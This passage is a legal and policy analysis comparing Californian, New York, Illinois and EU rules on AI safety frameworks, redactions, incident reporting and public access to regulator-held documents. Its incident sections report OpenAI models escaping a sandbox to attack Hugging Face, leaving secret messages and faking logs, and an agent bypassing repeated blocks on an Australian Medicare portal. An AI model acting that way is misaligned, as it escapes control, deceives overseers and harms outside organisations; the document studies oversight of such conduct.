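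The text of the amendment, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), supports METR's account of the framework and Morrison Foerster's account of the report. Section 1421 lists the same ten topics as California's law in almost the same words. The transparency report it requires has the same basic items and four summaries, and its rule on false statements has the same defence. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, and California's section has no equivalent of "in detail".

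A court would probably give the words "in detail" some effect, since New York's legislators copied most of the surrounding text from California's law and chose to add them. A framework with a single sentence on outside evaluators might satisfy California and fall short in New York. New York's "handles" may also demand slightly more than California's "approaches", because a company can have an approach to a problem it has not yet dealt with. Neither difference raises the standard of safety, and a company can describe a weak practice in detail.

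Californians may also benefit from the difference. A company subject to both laws has little reason to keep two frameworks covering nearly identical topics, so it will probably publish one detailed enough for New York.

New York also sets higher maximum penalties for repeat offenders: $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, these apply only to large frontier developers, and private citizens can't sue under the act. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to lead enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Her office has encouraged AI companies' employees to submit complaints, which could matter because employees are well placed to notice when a company departs from its framework.

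### New York's power to ask for more

New York can expand its publication duties without passing another law. Section 1429 authorises a new office in the Department of Financial Services to make rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. One example is requiring developers to send their frameworks to the office. SB 53 gives no California agency a similar power over what companies publish. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may seek the same role in AI.

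By late November 2026 the office, called DIGIT, had concentrated on registration and filing. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes an online portal and guidance on when to file summaries of internal-use assessments, but mentions no proposed or adopted rule on the content of frameworks. Developers will therefore probably begin 2027 with only the statute as a guide to how much detail their frameworks need.

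The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review the frameworks that companies submit. The act requires companies to publish their frameworks but not to submit them, so without a further rule the reviewers may have only the public version. New York still goes further than California, where SB 53 does not assign anyone to review frameworks.

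The state will also publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered. Each must file a disclosure statement that gives its addresses, its contacts and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. The published list must leave out the contacts, but the act doesn't expressly exclude the addresses or owners. The list will help the public see which companies should have a framework online, much as the EU's planned list will for models.

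Some New York legislators already want a stronger law. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill called RAISE Act 2.0, which would apply the existing maximum penalties to each day of a violation. A repeat violation lasting 30 days could bring fines of up to $90 million. The bill would also extend the law to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, and require a senior officer to certify the company's filings.

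### Illinois' later start

Illinois' framework requirement does not begin until 2028. The delay should make little difference to what the public can read in 2027, because the same large developers will already have to publish frameworks under California and New York law. It matters more for enforcement, because Illinois cannot hold a company to a framework before its own law requires one.

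## Redactions, summaries and trade secrets

A company that publishes a safety framework or transparency report in California may black out parts of it. Under subdivision (f) of section 22757.12, which Public.Law reproduces, each redaction must be necessary for one of these purposes:

- protecting the developer's trade secrets
- protecting the developer's cybersecurity
- protecting public safety
- protecting the national security of the United States
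- complying with a federal or state law

In the published document, the developer must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the concern behind it permits. The developer must also keep the removed text for five years.

Because a redaction must be "necessary", a company that can protect a secret by removing one number shouldn't remove the whole paragraph. The permitted grounds for redaction don't include avoiding embarrassment or keeping a contractual promise. A company that has promised to keep an outside evaluator's test questions private can't rely on the trade secrets ground, which covers only the developer's own secrets. It would have to argue that publishing the evaluator's secrets would break the law.

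The limit on the duty to explain is sensible, since describing a hidden weakness too precisely would help readers find it. But a company can nearly always say whether it removed a number, a name or three pages, and for what purpose. If it writes only "removed for safety reasons", it justifies the redaction without describing its character, so it probably hasn't met the duty.

The section doesn't say when the five years begin. If they run from publication, a company could discard text removed from a March 2027 report in March 2032, even if people were still using the model.

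New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 amendment that rewrote the RAISE Act, has the same grounds for redaction, duty to explain and retention period, so one redacted document should work for both states. The version the legislature passed in 2025, however, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), allowed redactions to protect the privacy of employees and customers. Developers did not have to explain what they had removed, but they would have had to keep the full text for as long as the model was deployed and for five years after that.

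The EU's rule for public summaries is looser than either state's. A company may leave out details that would weaken its safeguards, and also "sensitive commercial information", a phrase the Code's glossary doesn't define. On an ordinary reading, the phrase covers more than trade secrets. It could include a planned price, a customer's name or a test result that might worry investors. The company also doesn't have to explain a removal.

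### What counts as a trade secret

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both use the term "trade secret" without defining it, so courts would presumably turn to each state's general law.

Under section 3426.1 of California's Civil Code, a trade secret is information that has actual or potential economic value because the public, or others who could profit from it, don't generally know it. The owner must also make reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

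New York's courts have long relied on the 1939 Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. It describes a trade secret as a formula, pattern, device or compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. The Restatement excludes information about a single event, such as the amount of a secret bid. The 2025 bill defined trade secrets more broadly, as any financial, business, scientific or technical information that met tests much like California's. The 2026 amendment dropped that definition, which may have left New York companies with a slightly narrower ground for redaction.

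In the EU, Directive 2016/943 protects information as a trade secret if it meets three conditions. It must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Measure 10.2 of the Code doesn't use this definition, and its term "sensitive commercial information" could cover more than trade secrets.

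The easiest case is a training method that halves the usual cost of training a model and is known only to a small team within the company. It is a trade secret under all three definitions, but the company has little reason to describe it in a Californian framework or transparency report. The EU's confidential model report does cover training methods.

An evaluation score is harder to classify. Once a model is on sale, anyone can run a public test on it and get roughly the same score, so that score is hardly secret. Outsiders can't reproduce a score from the company's private test with the safeguards switched off. A rival might learn from that score how far ahead the company is, which could be enough to make it a trade secret in California and the EU. The claim seems weaker in New York, where a single result looks more like information about one event. If the company wants to hide the score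 only because it is embarrassing, the claim is probably weak everywhere, because a trade secret's value comes from what competitors could do with it.

A capability threshold, such as the score at which a company adds stronger safeguards, is a poor candidate for redaction as a trade secret. Competitors gain little from knowing it, and a company that has already published its threshold can't claim it is secret. Thresholds are also one of the ten topics a framework must cover. Subdivision (f) doesn't exclude any topic from redaction, but a company would need an unusually good reason to redact its thresholds.

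A company that wants to redact a safeguard's failure rate has a stronger case on public safety grounds than on trade secret grounds. But an attacker who sees only the rate learns just that it may be worth trying repeatedly. Disclosing the method of getting past the safeguard is much more dangerous, and a company can usually redact the method and still publish the rate.

The trade secrets ground is therefore strongest for information that the state documents seldom need to contain, and weaker for the scores, thresholds and failure rates that readers would use to judge a company.

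### Redacting and summarising

Readers of a redacted document can see that something is missing, but readers of a one-paragraph summary can't tell whether the company wrote two pages on the subject or two hundred, or whether the summary leaves out the worst result.

The EU's public version and the account of risk assessments in a state transparency report are both summaries. The redaction rule therefore covers less than it seems to. A company that doesn't want to publish a failure rate can leave it out of the summary, and then it has no redaction to explain.

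Companies have less freedom with the framework. They must publish the same framework they implement and comply with, so if staff work from a fuller version, the public one should show where text was removed. A company could still keep its framework general and put the details in internal procedures under another name. California's law doesn't clearly forbid this, but New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" makes it somewhat harder.

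The duty to explain redactions may encourage companies to summarise rather than redact. Redactions attract questions from journalists, and the company has to keep the removed text. If it claims to have removed a passage for public safety when it was trying to avoid embarrassment, it may break the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that leaves a fact out of a summary avoids these problems, unless the omission makes the summary misleading.

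Summaries can tell readers more than redactions, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk assessment from which Anthropic redacted an entire incident. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the assessment and published the criticisms. One was that the incident was among the most informative about the model's alignment, and that Anthropic could have printed an abstracted version. Readers knew that an incident was missing but learned nothing from it. A short summary with a note on what it left out would have served them better, but neither the Code nor the state laws require both.

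### An invented example

Suppose a company tests a new model for biological risk before releasing it in Europe and California. The company, the test and all the numbers here are invented. The model report that goes to the AI Office contains this paragraph:

> We gave the model 200 questions about solving problems in routine laboratory work, with its safeguards switched off. It answered 124 correctly (62 percent). Biologists averaged 108 (54 percent). Our framework requires stronger safeguards at 70 percent, and we expect our next version, due in four months, to pass that level. We then sent 500 harmful requests to the version we plan to release. It answered 15 of them (3 percent). Twelve of those 15 requests used the same method: [a description of the method follows].

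If the company decides that a public summary is necessary under Measure 10.2, it might write this for European readers:

> We assessed whether the model could help someone cause biological harm. Its results were below the level at which our framework requires stronger safeguards. Before release, we tested the model's safeguards against harmful requests.

For California, it might publish this in its transparency report:

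> We gave the model 200 questions about solving problems in routine laboratory work, with its safeguards switched off. It answered 62 percent correctly. Our framework requires stronger safeguards at 70 percent. We then sent 500 harmful requests to the version we plan to release. It answered [redacted] of them. [Redacted.]
>
> *Redaction note: We removed one number and one sentence. The number is how many harmful requests the model answered. The sentence describes the method that most often got past the safeguards. We removed both to protect public safety, because they could help people misuse the model.*

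The European summary is accurate, but its readers can't tell whether the model was 8 or 50 points below the threshold. They also don't learn that the safeguards sometimes failed.

Californian readers get the score and the threshold, and they can dispute the redaction note. The company has a good reason to remove the sentence, since it describes a method that works. Its reason for removing the number is much weaker, because nobody can misuse a model just by knowing that it answered 15 requests out of 500. Readers can object to this redaction without seeing the number, because the note identifies what kind of number it is.

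But the Californian version also leaves out that the model did better than the biologists and that the next version will probably pass the threshold. Nothing marks these omissions, because the company never put the facts in the transparency report and so had nothing to redact. Only the AI Office gets the forecast, which is arguably the most important fact in the full paragraph.

The company could also have used its European wording in California. That wording summarises an assessment and its result, which is roughly what SB 53 requires on those two points, and it would need no redaction note. The law permits and encourages the longer version but probably doesn't require it.

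### How often companies redact

No one seems to have published a count of how many safety frameworks or system cards carry redaction notes. The best-documented redactions are in other kinds of document, mainly the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models' remaining dangers are acceptable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) mentions five passages that METR read but Anthropic removed from the public version. METR (2025) compared the full and public texts of Anthropic's pilot report and found the redactions justified on balance.

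Evaluators redact their reports too. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. He added that none of this affected METR's conclusions. SB 53 doesn't apply to a report like this, but the comment shows that a few lines can describe the character of a redaction without revealing its contents. A developer covered by SB 53 would have to put such a description in the published document itself.

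These examples can't show how common redaction notes are in the documents that the state laws require. Such notes may well be rare, since companies write frameworks and system cards for publication and can leave out sensitive details from the start. A framework without redactions may therefore still omit some of what the company does.

### Who can check a redaction

Readers can challenge a weak explanation for a redaction, but they can't confirm that the redaction was necessary without seeing the missing text. SB 53 does not require developers to send the unredacted framework or transparency report to any state body. The five-year retention rule only ensures that the text still exists if an official asks for it.

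Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group, which campaigns for stricter rules, expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This seems right for redactions, since only someone who has read the full text can tell whether a company blacked out a bad result without good reason.

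California's Attorney General can probably obtain the text after opening an investigation. California's *Government Code section 11181* allows the head of a state department to inspect and copy records, subpoena documents and send a company written questions. In a 1961 case involving a company called Rocklite, the Supreme Court of California held that the Attorney General has these powers as head of the Department of Justice and can use them even when no formal hearing is pending. Gibson Dunn's *California's City and County Attorneys Poised to Flex Newly Granted UCL Investigatory Power* (2023) describes the same power to issue subpoenas before a lawsuit in cases of unfair business practices.

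Section 22757.12 doesn't mention these powers, but they very probably apply because the Attorney General enforces SB 53. A subpoena must still seek material relevant to an investigation, so it is poorly suited to routinely checking every company's redactions.

New York's 2025 bill would have made routine checks easy. Developers would have sent the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency services division the same redacted safety protocol they published. Officials could also have requested access to a version with only the redactions required by federal law, without first suspecting anything wrong. The bill would also have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, which would have helped anyone checking a summary against the underlying results.

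The 2026 amendment repealed that article before it took effect. The replacement keeps the permission to redact and a shorter duty to retain the removed text, but it has no right of access on request, no automatic copy for officials and no rule on repeatable test records. New York's attorney general can still issue subpoenas under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent illegality in business, so the amendment made the full text harder, but not impossible, to get. The act doesn't specify whether the frameworks that the Department of Financial Services may request would have to be unredacted.

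If the attorney general found an unjustified redaction, the company could face a penalty. New York's act penalises a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a framework with unjustified redactions is arguably not compliant.

The AI Office already holds the unredacted framework and model report, so it doesn't need a subpoena to get them. An official could compare the public summary with the full report and list everything the company left out. Challenging those omissions would be harder, because the term "sensitive commercial information" is vague enough to cover many of them.

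Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a developer may redact the auditor's report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, and public and national security. It must publish the redacted report and send it to the Attorney General and the emergency management agency. METR notes that both may request access to the unredacted report, which the developer must keep for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. This is close to the access that New York dropped, but it applies to the auditor's report and not to the framework itself.

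## Incident reports and internal-use assessments

The states that require developers to publish their frameworks and transparency reports keep incident reports and internal-use assessments confidential. California and New York exempt these documents from their public records laws. Lawmakers and the public instead get a yearly report on incidents that doesn't name the companies.

### What developers report, and how quickly

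Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, sets out four things for an incident report to include:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model

New York's section 1422, which the insurance publisher IRMI restates closely, has the same list. In both states, a developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

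California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York gives them 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also sets a 72-hour deadline, according to METR. New York's "reasonable belief" wording makes it harder for a company to postpone the deadline by prolonging its investigation. In California, a company could argue that it hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until it has established, for example, that a model's behaviour was deceptive.

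Three trade groups objected that even 15 days might be too short to establish all the facts. Their letter appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing. The objection is weakened by the fact that the report doesn't have to be complete. A company can write a short and plain statement early and correct it later.

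Under Commitment 9 of the EU's Code, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, the company must describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role and the corrective measures. It must also analyze the root cause, meaning the underlying failure that let the incident happen. A company can rarely finish this analysis in two days, so the later reports may be more informative than the first.

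The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates the difference. If California had required a report, OpenAI could have given the date, ticked "internal use", explained briefly why the incident qualified and written two sentences saying that models under test had reached the internet and broken into another company's systems. In a full EU report, OpenAI would also have to explain why its precautions failed and how the attack happened. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models exploited an unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages, then moved between machines until they found one with internet access.

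California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer, but section 22757.13 gives it no power to demand more detail. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that agencies need such powers because officials often can't know what to ask until after an incident. For example, they ask how hard the test environment in the Hugging Face incident was to escape and how long OpenAI took to notice, which a report that met only California's minimum requirements would not cover.

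### Models used inside the company

The public gets no transparency report on a model until its release, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the most serious risks may emerge well before then. SB 53 therefore requires large frontier developers to send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Developers file these summaries through the same secure portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

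In California, a developer that doesn't want to file every three months can choose another reasonable schedule without the state's approval. In New York, the developer must request a different schedule and get the state office's agreement.

If a company files once a year, in December, and it assesses a powerful new model in January 2027 and starts using it internally, California's officials might not hear about the assessment for eleven months. By then, the company could have released or replaced the model. California's officials would have to argue that a yearly schedule was unreasonable, whereas New York's could simply refuse it.

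The word "any" is a bigger weakness, because a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of reporting duty, without minimum requirements for the assessments, encourages companies to do fewer or less rigorous ones. The published framework, which the company must follow, only partly solves this, because a company can promise few assessments in it and so have few to send.

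The September 2025 analysis lists several amendments made "to address opposition concerns". One of them removed internal-use assessments from California's public documents, but the analysis gives no separate reason for that change. The trade groups' letter is probably the best indication of what the concerns were. It discusses trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, but by then the groups were objecting to the confidential filing that remained. They called the three-month schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries.

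To support this, they quoted the governor's expert group, which had advised companies to be careful about disclosing specific vulnerabilities. But in the same passage, the group accepted that companies can publish general details about risks "without undermining security". Its advice is therefore a much stronger argument for redacting the assessments, as companies may already do with their frameworks, than for keeping whole assessments from the public.

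The amendments also limited some categories of critical safety incident to cases where someone was harmed, a change that mattered in 2026.

### The yearly reports

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the Legislature as the recipient. New York's first report is due on 1 January 2028 and goes to the governor and legislative leaders. Neither section expressly requires the office to post its report online, although the California committee said the office would publish its report.

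The California and New York offices must omit information from their reports if it would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. California's report covers only incidents, so it need not include the number of internal-use summaries the state received. New York's must also include anything the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, so the office can explain how a type of incident happened or share a general lesson from the internal-use summaries.

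The California committee expected the reports not to reveal which developer an incident concerned. That will be difficult because so few companies are likely to report. If five companies are covered and a report describes a model that deceived its developer's monitoring system, each company not involved can rule itself out, leaving four candidates. If the report also mentions that the developer released a new model that month, only one candidate may remain. A journalist who has already heard about the incident may recognise it from one sentence.

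Officials can protect the company by removing those details, but then readers may learn only that there were, say, three incidents, one of them involving internal use. They can't tell whether three companies had one incident each or one company had all three. They also can't learn much from a change in the total. If incidents happened at random at a steady average of two a year, about one year in seven would have none, and about as many would have four or more. Totals are more useful in fields such as aviation, where officials receive far more reports.

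A report of zero incidents would be especially hard to interpret, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition was too narrow or that companies failed to report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

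In the EU, the public has mostly had to rely on what Commission spokespeople will confirm. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Commission had received an incident report about OpenAI's agents taking over a German wiki for software developers. Four security researchers had traced 14,666 edits, made between 11 May and 2 July, to 3,103 agents. A Commission spokesman would not give the date of OpenAI's report, so outsiders can't tell whether it was on time.

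### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks switched off. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the attack began during this test on 9 July 2026. The agents were looking for the test's answers.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to OpenAI's own test. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. The public learned of the attack from these announcements, without any state or EU filing becoming public.

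Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reported that a Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified the Commission, but wouldn't describe the notification. A week later, officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before these became public. In OpenAI's case, they presumably meant before the company's own announcement, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in.

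California required a report only if the attack met its definition of a critical safety incident, which New York and Illinois share. As Arnold and Llerena explain, three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury, and the attack caused none of the kinds listed. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer, but only if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

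The evidence of deception was thin when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July. It became stronger in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their investigation. According to Mission Local, the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

The law excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's report that the law expressly excludes tests like OpenAI's therefore seems too broad.

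The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. But this was an unsupervised cyberattack by models that had escaped their developer's control, and about 700 agents joined it. One could reasonably argue that OpenAI had to report it, but that argument would probably fail.

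Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Neither statement, as Mission Local quotes it, identifies which part of the definition the attack failed to meet. Attorney General Rob Bonta has opened his own investigation, and a court might disagree with the office.

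Even if New York's law had been in force, its shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the definition is the same. California's definition before the September 2025 amendments might have made a difference, because OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for not reporting if a loss of control had counted without an injury. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either.

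The attack fits the EU's definition more easily because it looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. Whether the Act covers tests before release is disputed, but according to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official told Euronews that it can apply if a model escapes and this affects the EU market. The EU's wider definition and root-cause analysis could add important information here, because METR and Redwood had agreed with OpenAI not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A proper EU report should cover both, though only officials would read it.

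If California's office keeps to its position, its first yearly report will probably leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent got around repeated blocks on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

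The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The dates for OpenAI's published reports and the prime minister's announcement come from Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent broke into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, after a review of past tests and training runs. |
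| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency running the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September | The agency's staff noticed the email. |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the flaw, informed Australia's digital intelligence agency and took the portal offline. |
| 16 September | OpenAI published six reports on misbehaving models but left this case out. |
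| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach. |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York. |

The agent got around blocks belonging to the Australian government, but this almost certainly wasn't a critical safety incident under SB 53. It caused no death or injury, and the law's deception category covers only deception aimed at the developer's own controls or monitoring.

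If the incident had qualified, OpenAI's response would have been too slow. Counting from 12 August, a report would have been due by 27 August in California and by 15 August in New York. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That explanation would be unlikely to excuse the delay under New York's "reasonable belief" wording.

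The EU position is less clear. A model breaking into a government server might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, but Services Australia rated the impact as low, and the server was outside Europe.

No report of the case to Californian or EU regulators is publicly known. Information Age's timeline up to 19 September includes OpenAI's email to Services Australia but no report to either regulator. That doesn't prove none was made, because Australian records wouldn't necessarily mention one and a Californian filing would be confidential.

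The public learned of the breach from Albanese, about two weeks after OpenAI's email and at least six weeks after OpenAI knew. OpenAI's policy puts incidents that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track" for publication, partly for security reasons. Australian officials also wanted control over the timing, and the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. There was a case for waiting while the agency took the portal offline and looked for further damage, but that can't explain OpenAI's silence before 10 September.

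Much of this timeline is public only because an Australian senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the government's records. On 23 November, the minister responsible released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

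## When documents held by an authority can reach the public

An Australian senator's request made the emails about the Medicare breach public. But a journalist who asks the AI Office for a model report faces a confidentiality rule meant for such documents, Article 78 of the AI Act. Articles 53(7) and 55(3) apply that rule to everything the office obtains from model providers under Articles 53 and 55, including information that is not a trade secret.

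### What Article 78 protects

Under Article 78, those who hold the information must keep it confidential so as to protect, in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
- the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
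- classified information

The duty binds the Commission, the national authorities that supervise AI products, the bodies that certify them and anyone else involved in applying the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs tests and fines, requires any outside expert the Commission hires to test a model to accept the same duty and maintain security protocols throughout the appointment.

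Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it once they no longer need it. After that, a journalist cannot get the document from the authority, even if the company still has it.

Article 78 does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings, so the AI Office could tell the public that a model is dangerous without releasing the report. The protection of trade secrets also does not apply in some cases listed in the EU's trade secrets directive, such as when someone reveals misconduct to protect the public interest.

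Article 78 requires confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law". The same phrase appears in the Act's explanation of the rule, on the European Commission's *Recital 167* page. Union law includes Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents, so Article 78 probably doesn't remove a journalist's right to ask for a model report, though it gives the Commission strong reasons to refuse.

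### Asking for a model report

Regulation 1049/2001 lets EU citizens and residents request documents that the Commission holds, including documents written by companies. Requesters need not give a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* reports that rules the Commission adopted in December 2024 explicitly limit requests to EU citizens and to those residing or registered in a member state. An American researcher would probably need help from someone in Europe.

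Officials should then read the report and decide which parts an exception covers. The Commission would probably cite the exceptions for commercial interests and for inspections, investigations and audits. Neither applies if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The exception for public security has no such limit, and it would probably cover a working method of getting past a model's safeguards. If officials are unsure whether they can release something, they must consult the company.

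For some kinds of file, EU courts let the Commission refuse access without examining each document, relying instead on a "general presumption" that release would cause harm. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* lists files on State aid, mergers, ongoing infringement procedures and ongoing anti-fraud investigations. In each of these fields, the law gives outsiders no right to see the file and binds the Commission to confidentiality. A person requesting a document can try to rebut the presumption, but must do so without having seen it.

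If the Commission refuses, the journalist can ask it to reconsider. After a second refusal, the journalist can sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration but can't order the Commission to release anything.

### The request for X's risk assessment

The closest precedent concerns the social media platform X. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must send the Commission a yearly assessment of the risks their services pose. In *X's DSA risk assessment*, the journalist Fanta asked for X's first assessment in September 2023, twelve days after the Commission received it. The Commission refused. It opened an investigation into X that December and later argued that a general presumption against disclosure covered the assessment. X published a redacted version in November 2024, on the last day the law allowed, but Fanta considered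 the redactions excessive.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, found maladministration in her *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026). Her main reason was that platforms must publish these assessments, so they can't expect the whole document to stay confidential. The Commission replied that it could not possibly assess whether the document contained commercially sensitive information. When Anjinho closed the case in May 2026, more than 31 months after the request, the Commission still had not agreed to examine the assessment for release.

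Her reasoning would be less helpful to someone asking for a model report, because no law requires a company to publish the full version. The Commission could also cite Article 78 and the regulation on fines, which gives access to the file only to the company accused. Normally, only that company's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see unredacted documents from others. These rules are closer to those for merger files than the rules for X's assessment were.

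The Commission treated X's assessment as part of its case file from the moment it arrived. It would probably treat a model report the same way, even if the journalist argued that the report is a routine filing and belongs to no investigation.

The Commission's 2024 rules list files that it presumes confidential. According to Privacy International, the list includes procedures under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, although no court had accepted a presumption for either. Privacy International's account doesn't mention the AI Act, but this may not help the journalist much, because internal guidance describes refusing requests without individual assessment even in some areas where the courts have "not (yet)" accepted a presumption. Two challenges to the 2024 rules were pending in the General Court in November 2025.

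### What the PTC Therapeutics judgment allows

A regulator has more freedom to release a company's file than the Commission's position suggests. In 2015 the European Medicines Agency decided to release a clinical study report that PTC Therapeutics had filed to get a medicine approved, and toxicology reports from two other companies on a veterinary medicine. The agency had examined the reports and redacted some passages. The companies sued, arguing that the agency should have presumed the entire reports confidential.

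The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) explains why the companies lost. A regulator may rely on a general presumption of confidentiality, but it never has to, because it can always examine the document itself. A company that objects must identify the passages concerned and explain how their release would harm it before the regulator decides, since judges consider only what the regulator knew at the time. PTC had neither identified the passages precisely nor supported its claim that others might misuse the data.

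By the same reasoning, the AI Office could probably release much of a model report over the company's objections. In the invented report on biological risk, the company could argue that its forecast for the next version would reveal its release schedule to competitors. It would have more difficulty identifying a commercial harm from publishing that the model answered 3 percent of harmful requests. The method that got past the safeguards would stay secret on security grounds.

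However, the medicines agency had already approved the medicines when it released the reports. The Court relied on this when it rejected the argument that release would disrupt the agency's decision-making. The AI Office does not approve models but supervises them for as long as they are on the market, so a company could claim that the office's work on its model is never finished. The company could also argue that Article 78 requires more secrecy than the law on medicines does.

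The judgment also doesn't require a reluctant regulator to give up a presumption against disclosure that the courts would accept. To overcome that presumption, a journalist would have to show an overriding public interest. In X's case, the Commission described the wish to check a platform's compliance as a private interest. The Ombudsman disagreed, and cited the fast pace of AI development as one reason the public has a growing interest in timely information about risks.

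That argument seems stronger for a model report, which covers dangers to people who have never used the model. But EU courts usually want more than a general appeal to transparency. The journalist would have a better chance with a specific reason, such as a serious incident involving the model.

### Requests and complaints so far

No request for a model report, or complaint to the Ombudsman about one, seems to be publicly known. The known complaints about the Code concern other matters. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups were about to complain about conflicts of interest among the consultancies that supported the drafting. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, filed a complaint that the Code excuses companies from supplying energy data that the Act requires.

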